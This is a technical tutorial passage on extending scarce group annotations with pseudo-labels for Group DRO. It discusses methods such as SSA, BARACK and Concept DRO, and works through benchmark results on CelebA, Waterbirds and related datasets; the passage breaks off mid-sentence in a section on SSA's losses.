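# Extending a few group annotations to a whole training set with pseudo-labels

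## Groups, worst-group accuracy and partly annotated data

A classifier can be right on most of its data and still be wrong most of the time on a small, recognizable group of samples. Group-robust training methods try to prevent this, but many of them need every training sample to be labeled with its group. Group labels cost money, so often only a small subset of the samples has them. Pseudo-labeling is one way to fill in the rest. A model trained on the labeled subset predicts the group of every other sample, and robust training then uses these predictions as if they were annotations.

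The standard example is CelebA, a public collection of celebrity face photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from non-blond hair. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a common image network (ResNet-50) on it. The network classified 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men. A wider search over training settings raised accuracy on blond men to 47.8%. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, ran the same experiment and got 95.7% on average and 39.7% on blond men.

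The make-up of the training set explains both numbers. It holds 162,770 photographs, including 66,874 of non-blond men and only 1,387 of blond men. A network that predicted "not blond" for every man would therefore be right about 98% of the men it trained on. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In CelebA, hair color is the class $y$, which the network should predict. Gender is the spurious attribute $a$, a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but should not decide the prediction. A group is a pair $g = (y, a)$, so CelebA has four groups. The minority group, blond men, has few samples and contradicts the correlation. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy among the groups.

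### Group DRO

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over all $N$ training samples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The attribute $a$ appears nowhere in this formula, and each group counts in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) averages the loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

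$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \hat L_g(\theta), \qquad \hat L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training samples in group $g$. A maximum over groups is awkward to optimize directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a maximum over weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and sum to one:

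$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta)$$

The two problems have the same solution, since the weighted sum is largest when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. But the weights can now move gradually. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, each with equal probability, then draw a sample from that group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of that group by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the larger the factor.
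3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, scaled by the new weight of the group.

In practice training uses small batches in place of single samples. Suppose a batch contains all four CelebA groups, the weights start out equal, and $\eta_q$ is 1 (a large value, chosen so that the shift shows after one update). With these invented losses the weights change as follows:

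| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor $\exp(\text{loss})$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Non-blond men | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| Blond women | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.17 |
| Blond men | 1.50 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 0.56 |

The next gradient step gives the average loss on blond men a weight of 56%, compared with 0.85% under ERM. If the losses stayed the same for a second update, the weight would rise to 83%. But as the network improves on blond men, their loss falls, and other groups gain weight once their losses are higher.

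On CelebA, Group DRO at first did no better than ERM. Networks of this size can fit every training sample, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point, both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO did better only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, Group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ERM 37.8%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. Average accuracy was two to three points lower under Group DRO than under ERM.

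Because small groups overfit more, they also tried adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is tuned by hand. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. With inferred groups, $n_g$ is the number of samples the group predictor assigns to the group, so assigning too many or too few also distorts this correction.

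A simpler use of the same group labels is to sample all groups equally often and otherwise train as usual. After the wider search over settings, this gave 83.3% on the worst group of CelebA, against 88.9% for Group DRO. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.3 points respectively, so this is at best weak evidence that Group DRO does better. A standard deviation of 2.3 points at 88.9% corresponds to a test group of roughly 180 photographs, so a difference of one or two points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends on only a few of them. The evidence for Group DRO is much clearer on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM, and Group DRO reached 77.7%.

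### When only some samples have a group label

Group DRO uses the group label of every training sample to draw the sample, update the weights and scale the gradient. Collecting these labels is often impractical. Sohoni and colleagues point out that groups are usually finer than classes, which can make each label more expensive, and that privacy concerns may prevent labeling. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, add that attributes such as ethnicity are personal data under laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a developer may need permission from every person in the dataset and may not be allowed to store this information permanently.

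What a developer can often afford is a small annotated subset. In the notation of Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, the training data then come in two parts:

$$\mathcal D_L = \{(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j, \tilde a_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}, \qquad \mathcal D_U = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad n \gg m$$

The group-labeled set $\mathcal D_L$ has $m$ samples labeled with both class and attribute, and the group-unlabeled set $\mathcal D_U$ has $n$ samples labeled with class only. In *BARACK*, $n$ counts both sets together, which matters when reading its formulas, though the difference is negligible when $m$ is small. In Nam and colleagues' smallest CelebA experiment, $m$ was 993 and $n$ was 162,770. The 993 annotated photographs included 8 blond men.

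Running the robust method on the annotated samples alone discards nearly all the data and gives poor results. Jung and colleagues tried this with a training method designed for fairness on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with group labels on 10% of the samples. The resulting classifier treated the groups less equally than one trained in the ordinary way on all the data, without using group labels.

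Pseudo-labeling keeps the unannotated samples in play. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few samples have labels and many do not, and both Nam's and Jung's papers credit it to a 2013 workshop paper by Dong-Hyun Lee. A model trained on the labeled samples assigns a probability $\hat p(a \mid x)$ to each possible label of an unlabeled sample, and the most probable one becomes the pseudo-label:

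$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_{a} \hat p(a \mid x)$$

Training then uses $\hat a(x)$ as an annotation. Many versions accept a pseudo-label only if $\hat p$ is above a confidence threshold, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often correct.

A pseudo-label is usually a guess at the label the final model should predict, so a wrong one trains the model to give a wrong answer. With group pseudo-labels, every sample keeps its real class label, and the pseudo-label only determines which group the sample's loss counts toward. A wrong group label would have no effect under ERM, but under Group DRO it shifts weight between samples. The main question about the approach is how much harm this shift does.

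The procedure has two stages. The first trains a group predictor on $\mathcal D_L$, and in some versions on $\mathcal D_U$ as well, and uses it to infer the attribute of each sample in $\mathcal D_U$. The inferred attribute and the known class form a pseudo-group $\hat g = (y, \hat a(x))$. The second stage trains a new classifier on the original task with Group DRO or a similar method, using pseudo-groups in place of annotated ones. Because the class is known, an error in the first stage can only move a sample to another group of the same class. If the class is hair color, for example, a blond man can be misplaced among the blond women but not among the non-blond men.

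The second stage also needs some group labels, because developers choose training settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Nam and colleagues reuse $\mathcal D_L$ for this validation. Sohoni and colleagues train on their annotated samples along with the unannotated ones and set aside a second annotated set of equal size for validation, so they need twice as many group annotations as they use for training.

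*Semi-supervised Group DRO* (Awasthi, Kale and Pensia, 2024) addresses a similar problem, but there each sample's group is known and class labels are missing, mostly in groups with little labeled data. Its pseudo-labels are therefore class labels, predicted by a classifier trained on a similar, well-labeled group.

### Where the methods come from

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 set out the two-stage approach. The earliest, by Jung and colleagues, is about fairness, where the attribute is something like gender or ethnicity and the aim is equal treatment. Their method, Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL), keeps the predicted group when the predictor is confident. Otherwise, it draws a group at random, in the proportions that the groups have within the sample's class. Any fairness method that requires group labels can use the resulting ones.

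Jung and colleagues don't measure success by worst-group accuracy. For each class they take the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups:

$$\Delta(f, y) = \max_{a, a'} \big|\, P(f(x) = y \mid a, y) - P(f(x) = y \mid a', y) \,\big|$$

They then report the maximum and the average of this gap over the classes. A classifier gets a perfect score of zero whether it is right on 60% of every group or on 95% of every group. Their results therefore help explain how wrong group labels affect training, but readers can't work out worst-group accuracy from them.

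Several earlier methods for handling spurious correlations, including one by Nam, trained without group labels by giving more weight to samples that an ordinary network misclassified or had difficulty fitting. These methods still needed a group-annotated validation set to choose their settings, and their accuracy depended heavily on that choice. Since the annotations were needed anyway, Nam and colleagues asked how low the worst-group loss could go if training used them directly. Their method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), trains a group predictor on both the annotated validation set and the training set, and adjusts the confidence threshold for each group so that the majority does not dominate the accepted pseudo-labels.

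Sohoni and colleagues introduced BARACK at about the same time as SSA and present it as a general framework that includes SSA as a special case. The name alludes to GEORGE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers for data with no group labels. BARACK's basic version is simpler than SSA because it trains the group predictor only on the annotated samples, with the class as an extra input. The paper's distinctive contribution is a set of theoretical bounds on how far the final worst-group loss can exceed the best achievable one, given the group predictor's error rate. Both papers report worst-group accuracy well above that of ERM, and in several cases close to that of Group DRO trained with all group labels.

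### The datasets

The experiments on worst-group accuracy in the SSA and BARACK papers use six datasets. The accuracies for the first three datasets below come from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained models with ERM until they fit the training data. Those for the last two come from Sohoni and colleagues.

| Dataset | Class | Attribute or groups | Training samples | Smallest group | ERM accuracy: average / worst group |
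|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or non-blond | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| U-MNIST | Digit below 5, or 5 and above | The ten digits | 43,570 | 234 (the digit 8) | 99.2% / 93.4% |
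| U-CIFAR10 | Animal or vehicle | The ten original classes | 36,133 | 204 (airplanes) | 99.5% / 88.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. The result has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. In CelebA, only the blond class is heavily imbalanced, with 22,880 women and 1,387 men. The non-blond class is close to balanced, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Gender is therefore a strong cue to hair color only for men, who are very probably not blond.

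The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "never" or "nothing", so a network can learn to predict contradiction from those words alone. In the sixth dataset, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is which of eight identities, including Muslim, female and Black, a comment mentions. One comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. Nam and colleagues reduce the attribute to "any identity" or "no identity" for training but still evaluate on the finer groups, so even a perfect group predictor would infer coarser groups than those used in evaluation. For ERM, they list 92.6% average accuracy and 57.4% worst-group accuracy.

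Sohoni and colleagues made U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 from two standard image collections by keeping only 5% of one digit or one object type. Unlike the minority groups of the other datasets in the table, the rare group here does not contradict a correlation. It is also a smaller share of the samples (about 0.55%, against 0.7% to 1.2%), yet ERM loses far less accuracy on its worst group than it does on the other datasets. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a collapse like the one on blond men requires a misleading shortcut as well as a small group.

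These datasets have group labels for all their training data, but the experiments withhold most of them. Researchers can therefore check the pseudo-labels against the true labels and compare the final classifier with one trained with all the group labels. Withholding labels also makes some of the datasets artificial tests of annotation. MultiNLI, for example, doesn't require a group predictor, because its attribute is whether one of four words occurs in the sentence, which a text search can determine.

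The choice of annotated samples deserves the same caution. Nam and colleagues use each dataset's validation split, or a fraction of it, as the group-labeled set. The CelebA split has about the same mix of groups as the training data, but the Waterbirds split has a larger share of waterbirds on land because its makers put half of the waterbirds there. When Nam and colleagues used a tenth of the Waterbirds split, the group predictor trained on 58 annotated images, 6 of them from the worst group, waterbirds on land. A random draw of 58 images from the Waterbirds training set would contain, on average, less than one image from that group.

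## Choosing samples to annotate and training the group predictor

A group predictor learns to recognize a minority group from annotated examples of it, but annotating randomly chosen samples yields few of these. Suppose a developer wants 32 annotated photographs of blond men from CelebA. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, so an annotator would have to check the gender in about 3,750 randomly chosen photographs. Because the class labels are already known, the annotator can instead check only the 24,267 photographs labeled blond. Of these, 1,387 (5.7%) show men, so finding 32 takes about 560 photographs.

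This saving requires knowing that the minority group is in the blond class. A developer who doesn't know this can annotate equally many photographs from each class, about 1,120 in total, which is still less than a third of the number needed with random search. The Waterbirds dataset is harder because each class has a minority of about 5%. Finding 32 waterbirds on land means checking about 625 of the 1,113 waterbirds, and finding 32 landbirds on water means checking about as many landbirds. Together, these checks cover about a quarter of the training set.

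The annotation budgets in the BARACK experiments don't include this search. Sohoni and colleagues give their method 8, 16, 32 or 64 annotated samples per group, drawn at random from each group using the dataset's complete labels. At 32 per group, CelebA needs 128 annotations for training and 128 for validation. Without the complete labels, a developer would have to annotate about 630 photographs (560 blond ones and 70 others) for each set of 128. The surplus consists almost entirely of blond women and has little value, since Sohoni and colleagues found that discarding annotations from the larger groups until all groups were equally large did not meaningfully reduce final performance.

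### Using a first model to guide the search

The search can be narrowed further with a preliminary model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, start from the observation that a random annotated subset has the same skew as the full data. Their method, Active Penalization Of Discrimination (APOD), begins with a small random set and then adds annotations one at a time:

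1. Train an attribute predictor on the samples annotated so far, and use it to sort the unannotated samples into predicted groups.
2. Find the group on which the current classifier does worst, relative to its average accuracy on that class.
3. Within that predicted group, pick the sample that is least similar to anything already annotated, and ask a person for its attribute.
4. Retrain the later layers of the classifier with a penalty on differences between groups, and repeat until the budget runs out.

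If $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of a sample, $\mathcal U_w$ the predicted worst group and $\mathcal S$ the annotated set, the third step picks

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal U_w}\ \min_{x' \in \mathcal S} \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2$$

The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to its nearest annotated neighbor, and the rule selects the candidate with the largest distance. The aim is to leave no part of the group far from an annotated example. Wang and colleagues report that APOD outperformed other methods with the same annotation budget on five datasets. They measured fairness by differences in error rates between groups, so their results don't measure the gain in worst-group accuracy.

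A rough calculation for CelebA suggests that a preliminary model could greatly reduce the number of photographs an annotator has to check. Nam and colleagues trained a gender predictor only on annotated photographs, using half of a set of 993. It recognized 68.7% of blond men and 96.3% of blond women. Among the blond photographs in the training set, a predictor with these rates would label about 950 men and 850 women as male. Since more than half of the photographs labeled male would show men, an annotator could find 32 blond men by checking about 60 of these photographs instead of about 560 unsorted blond ones.

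But these would all be men the predictor already classifies correctly. The 31% that it misclassifies as women would never reach the annotator, although training on them would help it most. Recall measured on the men found this way would also be too high. APOD has the same limitation, since it searches only within a predicted group. A developer who uses a guided search to find training examples therefore still needs a validation set sampled at random, at least within each class.

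### Splitting the annotations between training and validation

The first stage needs annotations both to train the predictor and to choose its settings. Nam and colleagues split their group-labeled set in half, one half for each purpose, and keep the split fixed. In their smallest CelebA experiment, four of the eight annotated blond men are used for training and the other four for validation.

With four blond men, measured recall can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the predictor gets three of the four right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 19% to 99%, so it could miss most blond men or almost none.

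Such a measurement is also a poor guide for choosing between predictors. If one predictor recognizes 85% of blond men, another recognizes 70%, and their errors are independent, the worse one scores at least as well on four photographs about 47% of the time, and strictly better about 16% of the time. Nam and colleagues chose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameter values by the lowest recall of any group, so their choice on CelebA could depend on a single photograph.

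Larger validation sets narrow the interval slowly. With 32 validation samples from a group, as in the main BARACK experiments, 28 correct predictions give an interval of about 71% to 96%. A developer with very few annotations could instead swap the two halves, train a second predictor, and measure recall on all 8 men. This would use every annotation for both training and validation, though 6 correct out of 8 would still leave an interval of 35% to 97%.

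The choice of samples also affects the final result. Sohoni and colleagues drew a new annotated set for each repetition. Because BARACK's results varied more, they ran it ten times per setting, compared with five for most other methods. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation of final worst-group accuracy was 5.9 points with 8 annotations per group and 0.9 points with 32. Some of this variation comes from random differences in training, but a developer annotates only once and must use the resulting set.

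### Annotated sets with different group proportions

The group predictor, like the final classifier, can wrongly rely on a correlation between class and attribute. On Waterbirds, a predictor that ignored the background and labeled every waterbird "water" and every landbird "land" would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every minority sample. Training on an annotated set with the same 95% correlation rewards this behavior, unlike training on a set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The Waterbirds validation split is balanced in this way, so the predictors that Nam and colleagues trained on it had an easier task than predictors trained on a random sample of the training data would have.

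CelebA's validation split has roughly the training proportions, and there the predictor does seem to use hair color as a cue to gender. These are the recalls of the version that learned from annotations alone:

| Annotated photographs (half for training) | Blond men among them | Recall: non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the validation split | 8 | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
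| 10% of the validation split | 18 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |

The predictor recognized men and women about equally well among non-blond people, but among blond people it was 27 points worse on men. Doubling the annotations raised recall on blond men by less than two points. BARACK's predictor, trained on 128 photographs with 32 from each group, reached 85.9% on its worst group. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a hundred or so balanced annotations can be more useful than a thousand random ones.

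Balancing changes which samples the predictor assigns to the minority. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a blond person is a man are

$$\frac{P(\text{man} \mid x, \text{blond})}{P(\text{woman} \mid x, \text{blond})} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{man}, \text{blond})}{p(x \mid \text{woman}, \text{blond})} \times \frac{P(\text{man} \mid \text{blond})}{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{blond})}$$

The last factor is about 1/16.5 in the training set and 1 in a balanced annotated set. A well-calibrated predictor trained on the natural proportions labels a blond person a man only if the image is more than 16.5 times as likely for a blond man as for a blond woman. With balanced training data, the image only has to be more likely for a blond man, so the predictor finds more of the blond men but also puts more women into their pseudo-group. Balanced annotation therefore raises group recall for the minority but lowers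 group precision.

Methods that correct pseudo-labels for imbalance can fail when the annotated and unannotated sets have different proportions. Nam and colleagues tried DARP and CReST, two such methods for data with rare classes. DARP assumes enough labeled data to estimate the imbalance, and CReST assumes the same proportions in the labeled and unlabeled sets. Nam and colleagues found that neither improved much on plain pseudo-labeling of the spurious attribute, and they suspect that the data violated these assumptions.

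In the extreme case, the annotated set contains no examples of a group, which is likely when the set is a small random sample. A random sample of 100 CelebA photographs includes no blond men about 42% of the time, and a sample of about 350 is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. A random sample of 58 Waterbirds training images would include no waterbirds on land about half the time.

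The effect of a missing group depends on what the predictor outputs. A predictor that outputs only the attribute, like the one in SSA, can still learn to recognize men from non-blond examples and may then recognize blond men, though perhaps unreliably. A predictor that treats each pair of class and attribute as its own category has no examples of the missing pair to learn from. It labels every blond man as a blond woman, so Group DRO never treats blond men as a separate group. Validation can't reveal this failure because there are no annotated blond men on whom to measure recall. Counting the annotated samples for each pair of class and attribute would reveal it, provided the developer knows which attribute values to expect.

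### The first stage of BARACK

BARACK's basic version uses the known class to rule out impossible groups. For a sample $x$ of class $y$, the network produces one raw score $h_g(x)$ for each group $g$. The method then adds the logarithm of $\hat\pi_{g \mid y}$, the group's share among annotated samples of that class, and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$\hat p(g \mid x, y) = \frac{\hat\pi_{g \mid y}\, \exp(h_g(x))}{\sum_{g'} \hat\pi_{g' \mid y}\, \exp(h_{g'}(x))}$$

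A group that belongs to another class has a share of zero, so its probability is zero. Suppose that the network gives a blond person's photograph these invented scores:

| Group | Raw score | Probability without the class | Probability with the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 2.0 | 46% | 0% |
| Non-blond men | 1.0 | 17% | 0% |
| Blond women | 0.5 | 10% | 27% |
| Blond men | 1.5 | 28% | 73% |

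If the predictor ignores the class, it gives the highest probability to a group that the photograph cannot belong to. Using the class leaves only the two blond groups, and the predictor chooses blond men. The last column assumes equally many annotated men and women in the blond class, so their shares cancel. If the shares were 94% women and 6% men, as in the training set, the same raw scores would give blond men a probability of 14%.

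Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a ResNet-50 that others have already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. (On U-MNIST a small untrained network takes its place.)
2. Train it to predict the group of each annotated sample, with random crops and flips to add variety. The loss is Group DRO, which here shifts weight to the group that the predictor recognizes worst.
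3. Measure the recall of each group on the annotated validation samples at regular intervals, and keep the version of the network whose lowest recall is highest.
4. Assign every unannotated sample to its most probable group. Annotated samples keep their true group.

Training the group predictor takes little compute because the annotated set is small. With 32 samples per group, the predictor trains for 1,000 passes over that set, which on CelebA amounts to 128,000 images, fewer than a single pass through the full training set. Sohoni and colleagues also tried a smaller network, ResNet-18, reasoning that little data calls for a smaller model, but it did worse on all datasets in preliminary tests.

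With 32 annotations per group, the predictor reached the following accuracy:

| Dataset | Lowest group recall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 83.5% |

The figures are lowest on U-CIFAR10, where the predictor has to separate four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, while CelebA and Waterbirds each have two attribute values. With 8 annotations per group, its lowest recall was 42.9%, but semi-supervised training on the unannotated images raised this considerably.

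Selecting the predictor by its lowest group recall protects small groups but does not account for group size. If the predictor recognized 90% of each blond group on CelebA, the pseudo-group "blond men" would contain 1,248 men and 2,288 women, so only 35% of it would be men. To detect this, a developer must also estimate precision, weighting the validation samples by the groups' true shares if the validation set is balanced.

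### Training without the class label

Sohoni and colleagues repeated their experiments without the class as an input. Final worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets, often by 10 points or more. On most of them, worse group predictions largely explain the drop, since the predictor's lowest recall was up to 20 points lower. They attribute this to the predictor no longer being able to focus on the attribute, because it also has to tell apart samples with the same attribute but different classes, such as blond and non-blond men.

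On U-CIFAR10, by contrast, the lowest recall fell by only 1 to 5 points, but final worst-group accuracy fell by 8 to 11. Sohoni and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that removing the class from the input changes the kind of error as well as the number. Without the class, which restricts an airplane to the vehicle groups, the predictor can assign an airplane to the birds, or a bird to the 204 airplanes. Lowest recall depends on how many members a group loses, not on where they go or which outsiders enter a small group in their place.

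A developer can keep a group predictor from choosing a group in the wrong class by giving it the class as an input. SSA prevents the same errors by predicting only the attribute and combining it with the known class. This experiment compares against a predictor that can make these errors, so it doesn't show that every group predictor needs the class as an input.

### The model from which training starts

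A few dozen annotations per group are enough only because the network has already learned useful features elsewhere. ImageNet training relies on human labels, and its photographs may overlap with those in other datasets. Sohoni and colleagues therefore repeated three experiments with RotNet, a network trained to recognize how an image has been rotated, which needs no human labels. They used it as the starting point for both stages and report final worst-group accuracy:

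| Dataset | Method | ImageNet start | RotNet start | RotNet start with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | BARACK | 89.6% | 73.3% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO, all labels | 90.9% | 79.6% | 85.1% |
| CelebA | BARACK | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Group DRO, all labels | 89.3% | 82.6% | 89.8% |
| U-CIFAR10 | BARACK | 94.5% | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| U-CIFAR10 | Group DRO, all labels | 97.0% | 93.6% | 96.4% |

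Augmentation here means random crops, flips and small rotations of the training images. The ImageNet columns don't use it for the final classifier.

Group DRO with all labels needs no group predictor, so any drop in its performance comes from the final classifier. On Waterbirds, switching to RotNet with augmentation lowered Group DRO by 5.8 points and BARACK by 6.6, so most of BARACK's drop there probably did not come from the predictor. On U-CIFAR10, the same switch lowered Group DRO by 0.6 points and BARACK by 4.8, which suggests worse group labels. On CelebA, the starting model made almost no difference to BARACK. A developer working with images unlike those in ImageNet, such as medical scans, may therefore not get the recalls above from the same number of annotations.

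### Attribute labels from vision-language models

Some pretrained models can supply attribute labels without any annotated examples. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images, $\phi_I$, and one for text, $\phi_T$, and training brings matching pairs close together. To infer an attribute, a developer writes a description $t_a$ for each value, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Each image then receives the value whose description is most similar:

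$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_a \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_a)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot inference, because it uses no labeled examples of the task. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, checked such labels against the complete annotations of three datasets. The third, MetaShift, contains cats mostly photographed indoors and dogs mostly photographed outdoors. The table gives the lowest recall of any group, with BARACK's predictor for comparison:

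| Source of the labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version (ViT-L/14) | 97.1% | 72.0% | 85.3% |
| CLIP, smaller version (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 68.1% | 84.9% |
| Clustering of the larger version's features | 62.4% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| BARACK's predictor, 32 annotations per group | 85.9% | 91.5% | – |

On CelebA, CLIP did better with no annotations than BARACK's predictor did with 128. On Waterbirds, it did about 20 points worse than the predictor, and the larger version of CLIP improved that result by only four points. CLIP evidently identifies gender in a celebrity portrait more easily than the background behind a pasted bird.

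One possible reason is that zero-shot models have spurious correlations too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studies this for class prediction, where a background can mislead the model about the object. When the prompts describe the background, the object may mislead the model instead. For example, a duck may make "on water" look like the better match. The paper also points out that the problem gets harder with several attributes, because the number of groups multiplies. Two classes and three attributes with two values each make 16 groups, and the model has to avoid relying on any of the shortcuts.

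Jiang and colleagues used the labels to reweight training, adjusting only CLIP's text prompts and keeping the model fixed. With the larger CLIP, they report 86.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA. Group DRO with true labels, applied to the same prompts, reached 87.4% and 88.9%. The small gap on Waterbirds is surprising given the 72.0% recall, but the two methods also weight groups differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) presents a method that needs reference images from each group to estimate how the group is distributed among CLIP's representations. When annotations are missing, a variant called DAT* infers the groups of these images from attribute prompts.

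### Describing the attribute with example images

A developer can also define an attribute with pictures from outside the dataset. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, generated 50 images for each attribute value with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For CelebA the prompts were "A photo of a female celebrity face" and the male equivalent. Their method, Concept DRO, then works in four steps:

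1. Train an ordinary ERM classifier on the original task, and use its second-to-last layer to turn any image into a list of features.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the features of the two generated sets. Its coefficients define a direction in feature space that runs from one attribute value to the other.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this direction and the features of each training image, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the similarities. Images in the curve with the higher mean get one attribute value and the rest get the other.
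4. Run Group DRO with the resulting groups.

Concept DRO works because a classifier that relies on a spurious attribute has features that represent that attribute. It reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. SSA reached 87.1% and 86.7% with 5% of the validation split, and 89.0% and 89.8% with the whole split. Concept DRO beat GEORGE, which clusters samples without any group information, even with only two generated images per attribute value.

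But these results depend heavily on the prompts. For the main Waterbirds experiment, Yang and colleagues knew that the land backgrounds were bamboo or broadleaf forest and the water backgrounds oceans or lakes, and wrote prompts accordingly. When they varied the prompts, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Source of the example images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images from the dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
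| Specific prompts ("bamboo trees", "celebrity face") | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Less specific prompts ("landbird habitat", "celebrity") | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| Generic prompts ("land background", "person") | 53.1% | 75.6% |

With generic prompts, the Waterbirds result was 53.1%, worse than the 62.6% of ordinary ERM. Yang and colleagues also choose the final classifier by worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups, since their setting has no annotated validation data. A developer in that position could end up with the 53.1% classifier and have no way to measure the problem.

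Validation can also overstate the quality of the training labels. On the Waterbirds validation split, where both backgrounds are equally common, Yang and colleagues report an average group precision of 88.6% and recall of 86.4%. Their other figures, evidently for the training data, are 76.3% and 83.9%. Precision falls much more than recall, as expected when the minority groups are smaller and the same error rate mislabels more examples from other groups as minority examples. These figures are averages over groups, so precision on the minority groups alone may well be lower.

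### Checking inferred labels with a few annotations

Jiang et al. and Yang et al. could check their labels because the benchmarks are fully annotated. In practice, a developer would have to annotate a small set to check the labels, and how much annotation this takes depends on what the check should measure.

Checking precision takes few annotations. CLIP assigns the right gender to at least 97.1% of each blond group in CelebA, so at least two thirds of the blond photographs it labels male should show men. An annotator who looks through about 50 of them can expect to find 32 men. This also supplies minority examples for training a predictor, with a fraction of the annotation the other searches need.

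Recall takes more work to estimate, because it depends on the men that CLIP labeled female. There would be at most about 40 of them among about 22,000 women, too few to find by looking through those photographs. The developer instead needs a random sample of blond men, which again means searching about 560 blond photographs to find 32. If CLIP labeled 31 of the 32 correctly, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 84% to 99.9%, which would rule out a failure like the one on Waterbirds, where recall on the worst group was 72%.

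## Learning from unannotated samples with confidence thresholds

A group predictor can learn little from four annotated photographs of blond men, but the unannotated CelebA photographs include more than a thousand others. SSA uses them by training the predictor on its own confident predictions. BARACK-SSL, a semi-supervised version of BARACK, does the same with two altered copies of each image. This training can raise recall on small groups, but it can also reinforce the predictor's mistakes.

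### The two losses in SSA

SSA trains its group predictor on half of the group-labeled set, $\mathcal D_L^\circ$, and on two thirds of the group-unlabeled set, $\mathcal D_U^\circ$. (It holds back the last third for a reason explained below.) On annotated samples, the predictor minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the true attribute gets a high probability:

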